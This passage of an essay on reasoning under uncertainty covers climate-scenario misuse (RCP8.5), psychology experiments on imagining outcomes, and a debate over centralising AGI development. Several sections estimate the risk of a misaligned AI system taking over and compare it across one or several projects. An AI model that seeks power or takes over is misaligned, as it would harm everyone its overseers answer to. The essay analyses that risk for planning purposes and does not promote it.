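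Some climate scientists were unimpressed. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but did not think this would make much substantive difference. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Michael Mann (2020) objected to the commentary and contrasted Hausfather's earlier estimate of about 3 °C of warming with the 3–5 °C that people usually cite from IPCC reports.

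Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* by showing that total carbon dioxide emissions between 2005 and 2020 were within 1 per cent of those in RCP8.5. They also considered it the best match until mid-century under existing and announced policies, and therefore useful for assessing physical risks over the next few decades.

The agreement is real, but it is weak evidence about emissions in 2100. The world emitted roughly 600 billion tonnes in those fifteen years, about 8 per cent of the 7,300 billion that RCP8.5 assumes for the whole century. A running total also changes little when annual emissions begin to depart from a scenario. If annual emissions had matched RCP8.5 for twelve years and then fallen 5 per cent below it for three, the totals would still differ by only about 1 per cent. Hausfather and Peters replied that when they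 applied the same test to the newer scenarios, two middle ones fitted near-term emissions much better than the highest did. Schwalm and colleagues maintained that RCP8.5 was the best choice up to mid-century.

Both sides could be right about different uses of the scenario. An engineer designing a drain to last until 2045 can use RCP8.5 with little harm if it is close to actual emissions until then. An economist who uses it to estimate the damage in 2100 from carrying on as usual is relying on the scenario's later decades, which past emissions cannot confirm.

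### The new high scenario

The next set of scenarios, for CMIP7, lowers the top of the emissions range. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (April 2026) wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They designed the new High scenario to be "as high as plausible" if governments roll back existing policies.

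The table uses estimates from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), which ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | Climate policy | CO₂ emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | Total CO₂ 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | none | 126 | about 7,600 | 4.6 °C (3.5–6.2) |
| High (new) | existing policies rolled back | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
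| Medium (new) | frozen as of 2025 | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |

The ranges in brackets show how uncertain the climate's response is for given emissions. The IAMC, the consortium of researchers who build such scenarios, warns in its explainer that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100. So a study of life at 4 °C can still be useful even though rapid growth in coal use has become implausible, but its author needs to say that the premise is now a strong climate response to fairly high emissions.

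Every scenario in the new set includes some climate policy, so the set no longer has the kind of baseline that readers mistook for a forecast. In his newsletter, Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, notes that High is an exploratory scenario and not a reference case. Van Vuuren and colleagues also warn against treating Medium as the most likely outcome. Readers may still treat it that way because its name sounds moderate and it assumes that current policies stay as they are.

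Van Vuuren and colleagues assume in every scenario that climate change does not damage the economy or population producing the emissions, because other researchers will estimate that damage later. They acknowledge that this assumption matters most for the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest. A world that warms by more than 3 °C might become too poor or disrupted to keep emitting so much, which would make the High scenario less plausible than it looks.

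The retirement of RCP8.5 led to another misreading. President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", but only the assumption about emissions had failed. To prove the projections wrong, a critic would have to show that those emissions would not cause the warming the models calculated.

People who want to celebrate progress can make the same mistake. Hausfather and colleagues compare the new Medium scenario with the average of the earlier no-policy scenarios, about 3.5 °C, and find a reduction of around 0.7 °C. They call even this an estimate, because nobody knows where emissions would have gone otherwise. Anyone who treats RCP8.5, the old top scenario, as the former forecast would credit climate policy and clean technology with a reduction of about 1.7 °C, more than twice as much.

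### Should authors give probabilities?

Climate researchers had argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios long before RCP8.5 existed. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. Its next assessment combined them with several climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100, again without probabilities. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in a 2001 commentary in *Nature*, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* He thought policy analysts could not judge how serious the risk was without probabilities, and would work out their own if the experts gave none.

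Readers' own probabilities could differ widely. A reader who considers every temperature in the range equally likely would put the chance of more than 5 °C at 0.8/4.4, or 18 per cent. A reader who thinks the middle of the range most likely, with the probability falling evenly to zero at both ends, would put it at ½ × (0.8/2.2)², or about 7 per cent. The IPCC's range alone gives neither reader a reason to change their estimate.

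Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in the same journal that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated observations, which do not exist for the development of societies over a century. Emissions also depend on choices that people have yet to make. Probabilities from experts, they argued, would therefore give a false impression of knowledge and hide the uncertainty. They preferred to present scenarios as "if this, then that" statements. Nakicenovic later co-wrote the paper on RCP8.5.

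Schneider's prediction about readers was correct. Within months, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the IPCC's emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 per cent range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C. Authors who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" also implied a probability, without calculating one. A probability from Riahi and colleagues might not have prevented this relabelling, since some headlines dropped the Bank of England's condition even though the Bank had stated it.

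Grübler and Nakicenovic's claim that probabilities need repeated observations is weaker, since de Finetti's bets also give probabilities for events that happen only once. Their stronger argument is that a government choosing a climate policy needs to know what each option would lead to, and has no use for the odds that it will pick a particular one.

But most people who use climate scenarios cannot choose the world's emissions, so other people's choices are one of the things they are uncertain about. Suppose a coastal city can build a sea wall for 10 million dollars that would prevent 200 million in damage, but only in a high-emissions future. The wall is worth building if that future has more than a 5 per cent chance. The city's engineers have to judge whether it does, and declining to name a number does not help them.

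The objection about false precision also has some force, because the estimates depend heavily on method. In 2017 Adrian Raftery, who had worked on the whale quotas, and his colleagues extrapolated trends in population, income and the carbon emitted per dollar of output. Their median forecast was 3.2 °C of warming by 2100, with a 5 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C. This assumes that such trends will change about as much in the future as they did in the past. Anyone who expects a technological break or a collapse of climate policy has good reason to reject the figures. But that is a reason to give a wide range or several estimates, because giving no probability leaves readers with even less guidance.

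Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, because they say researchers do not widely share the necessary judgements. (The AI governance researchers who described levers for soft nationalisation also gave none.) Yet Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", and expect people to consider the extreme scenarios less likely than the ones in between. They are therefore ranking the scenarios by probability without giving numbers. I think they could go further without overstating what they know, for instance by reporting how widely experts disagree about the chance that emissions will reach the High path.

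### The executive order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order on how federal agencies should use research. The order gives the use of RCP8.5 as an example of bad practice. It describes the scenario as a worst case based on "highly unlikely assumptions", such as burning more coal by the end of the century than estimates suggest is recoverable, and notes that scientists have warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

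The warning is accurate, and the point about coal has support. Hausfather and colleagues recall that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. The order also illustrates Schneider's argument, because the scenario's developers had not given it a probability and the White House supplied one in words.

The order then sets a general rule that agencies must be transparent about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only if these are legally required or otherwise relevant to the agency's action.

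The demand for openness is sensible, but the restriction on use is harder to apply. A dam operator should map the land that a failure would flood, even though doing so relies on a highly unlikely assumption. The exception for pertinent scenarios presumably covers this case, but then it may cover nearly any case an agency wants it to. "Highly unlikely" also has no numerical definition. On the US intelligence scale, "highly improbable" means 5 to 20 per cent, and an agency that ignored every danger in that range would be reckless.

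The group Stand Up for Science organised an open letter against the order, and thousands of scientists signed it. Their main complaint was about who would enforce the order, not about its account of RCP8.5. The order borrows goals such as reproducibility and openness about error from researchers who want science to be more reliable, but it puts political appointees in charge of enforcing them and of correcting what the appointees judge to be violations. The critics feared that officials would use these powers to discard inconvenient findings. Mann and several other scientists made a similar case in the *Guardian*.

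This objection is compatible with the order's statement about RCP8.5. An official could reject a study for calling the scenario "business as usual", which would be a fair criticism, or for using it at all, even if the study correctly labels it a worst case. The wording gives the official considerable discretion over which of these counts as a violation.

### Experiments on imagining and explaining

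Hausfather and colleagues say RCP8.5 came to be read as a forecast because of a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who write the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Another possible cause is that imagining or explaining an event can make it seem more likely, an effect that CIA analysts noticed when they studied unlikely events and that psychologists have tested. The psychologists did not study RCP8.5 or reports about AI, so applying their findings to either is an inference.

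Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. In the results, published in 1978, those who had imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than did those who had imagined a Ford victory. A second experiment, about a college football team's season, produced a similar effect. Carroll attributed this to how easily an imagined event comes to mind. The election was close, however, and people may be harder to sway about an event they consider very unlikely.

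In a related study reported in 1982 by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, some householders imagined themselves enjoying cable television while others only received information about it. When a cable company later offered the service, 47 per cent of the first group subscribed, against 20 per cent of the second. The difference could reflect a stronger wish for cable as much as a changed estimate of probability.

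Imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Those students thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. An author who struggles to describe a nationalised laboratory might therefore come to think nationalisation less likely.

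Adding detail to a scenario can make even professionals judge it more probable. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the combination.

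Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. An invasion gives the suspension a cause, so the longer story is easier to believe. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. An analyst who had seen both might have noticed the problem. The wording of the question also matters. In another test in the same paper, 65 per cent of participants made the mistake when they estimated percentages of a group of men, but only 25 per cent did when they estimated how many men out of 100. In 2021 Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues published a preregistered replication of a later study of the fallacy and found that asking for frequencies did not eliminate it.

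In a 1991 review of research on imagining and explaining, Derek Koehler concluded that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. During the task they view the problem as if the hypothesis were true, interpret the evidence accordingly and look for more that fits, and they do not fully return to their earlier view afterwards. In one of the studies he reviewed, Lee Ross and colleagues gave participants a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. Participants then considered that event more likely, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

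Working out what would follow from nationalisation is a task of this kind, as is spending three years modelling the effects of RCP8.5 on coral. But the experiments usually measured beliefs within minutes, mostly among people with no professional knowledge of the subject. They do not show how much of the effect would remain after years of work, or whether a scenario's readers are as susceptible as its author.

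Considering alternatives weakens the bias. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) asked some participants to explain one hypothetical outcome and others to explain two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first, because it led people to think of further possibilities on their own. The second explanation helped much less when participants found that outcome implausible, so adding a token alternative is unlikely to help much.

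Considering too many alternatives can also distort probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada, including its break-up. They came to see each possibility as more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the most open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent exposes the excess, but the experts still have to decide which estimates to lower.

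## What a conditional argument leaves out

Readers often think of alternatives that an author has missed. Forethought compared having one AGI project with having several, and tentatively opposed centralising because it would concentrate power. The comparison drew dozens of replies, and two readers each named an argument they thought important enough to change the conclusion.

### A slowdown that counts on both sides

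One reader wrote that Davidson and Hadshar had missed "the most important consideration", that centralising would probably slow progress in AI capabilities massively. Asked whether the Manhattan Project had been slow, the reader said it had not, but that it did not replace competing projects, because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it. The reader thought nuclear fusion was a better precedent, because many teams were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one large reactor design won most of the government money and progress became very slow.

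Others doubted this history. Fusion may have needed better magnets, materials and electronics first, in which case its difficulty led to centralisation, not the other way round. But those advances arrived over several decades, and today's fusion start-ups combine different ones in different designs, so it is odd that the start-ups all appeared at about the same time. The exchange ended without agreement.

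The authors had mentioned a possible slowdown, but only as a point against centralising, because it might keep the United States from extending its lead over China. The reader thought a slowdown was a strong reason to centralise, because it would give researchers more time to learn how to align AI. One author called this a reasonable position, but did not favour a delay that came from bureaucracy and made the project less competent.

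A slowdown is not even certain. Another reader thought a monopoly could charge high prices, pay its researchers less and so reach AGI sooner. In a further reply, someone pointed out that thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging determine how fast a laboratory works, and guessed that a badly run project with ten times the budget might still make less progress.

If there is a slowdown, it could weaken Forethought's conclusion or reverse it, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Suppose the extra concentration of power is as bad as adding 4 percentage points to the risk of an AI takeover, and the delay cuts that risk by a fifth. For somebody who puts the takeover risk at 10 per cent, the delay removes 2 points, so centralising is still bad, but half as bad as before. For somebody who puts it at 50 per cent, the delay removes 10 points, and centralising becomes good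 by 6 points. Davidson and Hadshar put the danger from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, so on these numbers the slowdown would weaken their conclusion without reversing it.

### More draws from the urn

In the other argument, building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems, and more projects mean more draws. The reader who made this argument believed that attacking humanity is easier than defending it, so one misaligned system could be enough for a catastrophe even if somebody else had built an aligned one three months earlier. More draws add risk even if nobody races. Competition may add a separate risk by tempting companies to cut corners, which puts more misaligned systems in the urn.

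One author answered that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and was more worried about a misaligned system with no rivals than one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. The other argued that one good project could save the rest by sharing a solution to alignment, producing convincing evidence that standard training methods lead to AI that seeks power, or showing that safe development can be profitable. The reader gave these achievements, if they happened, a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors.

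Suppose each of n projects independently has a 5 per cent chance of building a misaligned system. If one misaligned system is enough to cause disaster, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If one aligned system is enough to prevent it, disaster requires every project to fail, and the chance is 0.05ⁿ.

| Assumption | One project | Three projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system is enough for disaster | 5% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
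| One aligned system is enough to prevent it | 5% | 0.01% | under 0.0001% |
| All projects use the same methods and succeed or fail together | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Moving from three projects to one therefore removes about 9 points of risk under the first assumption, adds 5 under the second and makes no difference under the third. Since concentrated power adds 4 points, the first assumption would reverse Forethought's conclusion and the second would more than double the margin behind it. The author who defended the good project suspected that having one good project matters more for the next few years, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

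The same author said they had wanted to include this debate in the comparison but felt it would over-complicate things. So they knowingly left out an argument that could reverse their conclusion and gave readers no sign of it.

### The branch in which the premise fails

Davidson and Hadshar did at least compare a world with one project to a world with several. An author who works out only what nationalisation would lead to has left the other world blank, and we can calculate how much that matters. With N for nationalisation and X for fewer serious accidents, as before, write p for P(N), a for P(X|N) and c for P(X|not N). The overall probability is then

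P(X) = pa + (1 − p)c

The argument about nationalisation places no restriction on c, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting c to 0 gives the lowest possible total and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

pa ≤ P(X) ≤ pa + 1 − p

Let a be 80 per cent, and take p from the forecasting workshop, which gave 4 per cent for nationalisation in its narrow sense and 34 per cent for any government-led project. (Both figures assume that the AI system in question first appears in the United States by 2035, so the totals do too.)

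| Premise | p | Lowest P(X) | Highest P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation during the project | 4% | 3.2% | 99.2% |
| Government-led project | 34% | 27.2% | 93.2% |

With the less likely premise, a reader who accepts the whole argument learns almost nothing about whether accidents will become rarer. The two ends of the range are always 1 − p apart, whatever the value of a. Better research on nationalised laboratories can therefore shift the range up or down, but it cannot narrow it.

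Information about c, the probability that accidents become rarer without nationalisation, can narrow these ranges. If the reader is confident that c is between 30 and 60 per cent, the range shrinks to 32–61 per cent for the 4 per cent premise and to 47–67 per cent for the 34 per cent premise.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far we have assumed that *a* is exactly 80 per cent, but the analyst who calculated it may have made a mistake or overlooked something. This second gap applies if nationalisation happens, so it remains even for a reader who cares only about that case.

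Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied the problem in scientific reports about catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, this is really the chance of the catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. Write S for "the argument is sound" and, for the moment, X for the catastrophe:

P(X) = P(X|S) × P(S) + P(X|not S) × P(not S)

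Suppose the argument looks solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the argument was flawed.

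The share of papers that are flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimated that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Papers can also be wrong without being retracted. The flaw may be in the calculations, in the model of the particular case, or in the underlying theory. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the explosion's energy.

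Their main example is a particle collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential 1999 analysis put the danger below two in a billion per year. The physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and that if these produced dangerous debris, it would end up in stars and destroy them more often than astronomers observe. But the argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated danger.

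The safety case did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs an estimate of P(X|not S) rather than an assumed value of 1.

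Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva could produce dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano defended its safety with three successive arguments. Several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If that is wrong, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that ordinary matter could stop. If that is wrong too, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail.

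Ord and colleagues thought this was good practice but not enough. If society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives, then with 6.5 billion people at stake the second half of the sum has to stay below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one argument of this quality in 10,000 contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for that confidence, so they concluded that the safety report should not settle the question. CERN, which runs the collider, switched it on anyway. The Earth's survival since then proves little, because disaster was very unlikely even on the pessimistic figures.

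According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A calculation may well produce such a number, but nobody's arguments are reliable enough for it to be their actual degree of belief.

### The formula for ordinary probabilities

Ord and colleagues stress that their correction matters most for tiny probabilities. If an argument puts a probability at 10 per cent, a small chance that the argument is flawed might change the figure only to 10.001 per cent. That holds when the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, but arguments about nationalisation are much less reliable. An argument with five independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to be right, has only a 59 per cent chance of being right throughout.

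Suppose, then, that an argument supports a 90 per cent chance of fewer accidents after nationalisation, that it has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and that fewer accidents would have an even chance if it is not. The probability a reader should use is

P(X|N) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.74

The 0.5 is a judgement, and should reflect what the reader would believe about nationalised laboratories without the argument. If it could be anything from 0 to 1, the result lies between 54 and 94 per cent. 0.5 should not be the default. For example, if the most likely flaw is that the analyst forgot about incompetent management, the figure should be lower.

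The workshop gave its premise a 4 per cent chance, so lowering the probability of fewer accidents under that premise from 90 to 74 per cent lowers the overall probability by 0.64 percentage points. For an official who is about to take over a laboratory, it falls by the full 16 points. The reliability of the argument therefore matters most to people who will have to act if the premise comes true. Forecasters most need to know what happens if the premise is false, which the argument doesn't examine.

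### Total evidence and crucial considerations

In the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the name "requirement of total evidence" to an older rule that when we apply probabilities to a real situation, we should base them on everything we know that bears on it. In a standard example, Petersen is a Swede, and few Swedes are Roman Catholic, so he is probably not Catholic. But he has also made a pilgrimage to Lourdes, and most people who do that are Catholic, so he probably is. Neither argument is faulty, but somebody who knows both facts cannot rely on just one of them. They need to estimate what proportion of Swedish pilgrims to Lourdes are Catholic.

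Much of the writing on AI centralisation consists of arguments like the two about Petersen. For example, Forethought argues that a single project would be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target.

The requirement applies to people forming beliefs and covers what they know, so a paper does not have to include everything. Carnap also allowed people to ignore evidence that makes no difference to the result. A paper can therefore follow a single line of reasoning, as long as neither its author nor its readers treat its conclusion as their overall view.

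Making an argument conditional also doesn't protect it from considerations nobody has thought of. Bostrom calls a consideration crucial if taking it into account would overturn our conclusion about what to do, rather than merely adjust it. In a 2014 talk, he used the question of whether to vote to show how such considerations can pile up. We should vote to help the better candidate win. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so the time is better spent elsewhere. Then again, the result affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it may make voting worthwhile. However, an election close enough for one vote to matter suggests that the candidates are about equally good or that voters can't tell which is better, so voting may not be worthwhile after all.

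One of Forethought's readers had a similar experience while drafting an article on the same question. The reader came across the worry that the Trump administration would put somebody careless in charge of a national AI project, and stopped weighing the benefits against it. That worry is crucial only for a project that starts soon, since a later president would appoint someone else.

How much confidence can an argument deserve if considerations like these may still be missing? Suppose two remain undiscovered, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of reversing the conclusion. The present direction is right if neither reverses it or if both do, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With k such considerations, each with a chance f of reversing the conclusion, the probability is

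½ + ½ × (1 − 2f)ᵏ

If five missing considerations each have an independent 20 per cent chance of reversing the conclusion, the probability that the conclusion is right falls to 54 per cent, little better than a coin toss. Working out the existing argument in more detail does not raise this probability, but looking for missing considerations does.

### The objection that every analysis omits something

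Every analysis leaves something out, but it can still support a conclusion. Ord and colleagues faced the objection that their reasoning would undermine every argument, since any argument might be flawed. They replied that a second, independent argument reduces the chance of error, though nothing eliminates it. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 40 per cent chance of being unsound, and they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is only 16 per cent. Two papers that both assume China will not respond are not independent, because a response would undermine both.

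Whether an omission matters depends on how much it could change the result. If the factors an analyst has considered give centralising a score of −8, and everything left out could add or subtract at most 3, the total is between −11 and −5, so it stays negative. If the score were −2, the total could be anywhere from −5 to +1, and the omitted factors could make it positive.

An author can also leave out a factor that is independent of the choice. If a pandemic is just as likely with one AI project as with several, and would do the same harm, it does not affect the comparison between them. Ord and colleagues used this reasoning to answer another objection, that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out.

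This reasoning requires some care, because a factor that the choice does not affect may still change how much the choice matters. The difficulty of aligning AI might be the same however many projects there are. But in the earlier example, cutting the takeover risk by a fifth lowered it by 2 points if AI was fairly easy to align and by 10 if it was hard, so an author could not leave that difficulty out of the comparison.

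Finally, an analyst who cannot estimate a factor may still be able to bound it, as with the range of 30 to 60 per cent for the world without nationalisation. Sometimes a bound on one side is enough. If an argument already favours centralising and the omitted factor could only strengthen the case, including it would not reverse the conclusion. But the analyst has to be right about whether the factor strengthens or weakens the case, and Forethought and its reader disagreed about this for the slowdown.

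### When other things are not equal

Authors often deal with omissions by adding "other things equal". This is harmless if the premise does not affect those other things, but nationalisation would affect many of them.

Forethought handles this well in its discussion of security. It claims only that a single project would be more secure, all else equal, and immediately warns that all else might not be equal, since the attacks could change too. Suppose a country's hackers make two independent attempts on AI companies, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. If a central project halves the chance of success per attempt, the chance of theft from two attempts falls to 19 per cent. But if the project's importance leads the hackers to make five attempts, it rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Centralising then makes theft more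 likely, even though it would make theft less likely if the number of attempts stayed the same.

Forethought seemed to be comparing the two arrangements at the same date, when a central project might have more powerful models that were more worth stealing. One reader suggested comparing them at the same level of capability, and treating the earlier arrival of that level as a separate effect. This is an improvement, because a theft does more damage when the stolen model is more powerful. But it does not hold everything else constant, because the project's existence would still be a signal to China, whatever its models could do.

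An estimate that holds other things equal is still useful as one part of an overall estimate, but it is a mistake to report it as the whole. The Bank of England got its recession forecast wrong partly for this reason, because other things in the economy changed along with interest rates.

### Listed omissions and blanket disclaimers

Authors usually say so when they know their work is incomplete, but some ways of saying it are much more useful than others. Forethought labels its comparison a rough research note and adds that it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It also describes its series on an international AGI project as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. These statements are honest, and they help readers judge how finished the work is. But they could be attached to a paper on any subject, so they don't help readers identify which conclusion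 might be wrong or why.

A one-sided argument can give readers a better warning by naming the main concern it leaves out. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explores why a single successful AGI project would be dangerous and describes itself as deliberately one-sided. It also names the main worry on the other side, that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards, so readers know what to look up next.

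Alongside its general label, Forethought's comparison lists seven ways its best guess could be wrong. On security, the authors cannot see why the government would be unable to protect several projects, but they admit that they are not experts. On regulation, they acknowledge that good rules are hard to write, especially in such a young field. Each entry names a belief that the conclusion depends on, and most show which way the conclusion would move if that belief were false, but none show how far it would move.

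Naming a specific omission lets readers adjust the conclusion using what they know about the government, which a blanket disclaimer does not. Suppose an argument supports a 90 per cent chance of fewer accidents after nationalisation. A blanket disclaimer might persuade every reader to lower that to 74 per cent. Now suppose the author writes instead that the argument leaves out the possibility of careless leadership, which would reduce the chance to 30 per cent. A reader who thinks careless leadership is 5 per cent likely would arrive at 87 per cent, and one who thinks it is 80 per cent likely would arrive at 42 per cent.

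The most useful entry therefore says which way the omitted factor pushes, how large it would have to be to reverse the conclusion, and what evidence would help settle the matter. For Forethought's guess that centralising is net bad, and with concentrated power again costing as much as 4 points of takeover risk, three further entries might look like this:

| Omitted factor | Direction | What would reverse the conclusion | Useful evidence |
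|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | for centralising, if researchers use the time for safety | a delay that cuts takeover risk by more than 4 points | the speed of other research fields before and after they merged |
| Fewer attempts at AGI | for centralising if one misaligned system is enough for disaster, against it if one aligned system can prevent disaster | fewer draws that cut the risk by more than 4 points | how well AI-assisted defence holds up against AI-assisted attack |
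| Who runs the project | against centralising, if the president appoints somebody careless | an appointee careful enough to cut the risk by more than 4 points | the law that sets up the project, and the first appointments |

An author might fill such a list with minor items and leave out the embarrassing one, or make it so long that nobody notices the entry that matters. Starting the list with anything that could reverse the sign of the conclusion helps readers notice it. To guard against omissions, Ord and colleagues recommend having one team try to assess the risk objectively while a team of devil's advocates tries to show there is a danger, with each criticising the other in several rounds.

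Forethought's readers acted as an unofficial second team, and they could find the missing arguments because the first team had published its reasoning. But they should not have had to find the urn argument, which the first team already knew and could have added to its list in one sentence without complicating the rest of the paper.
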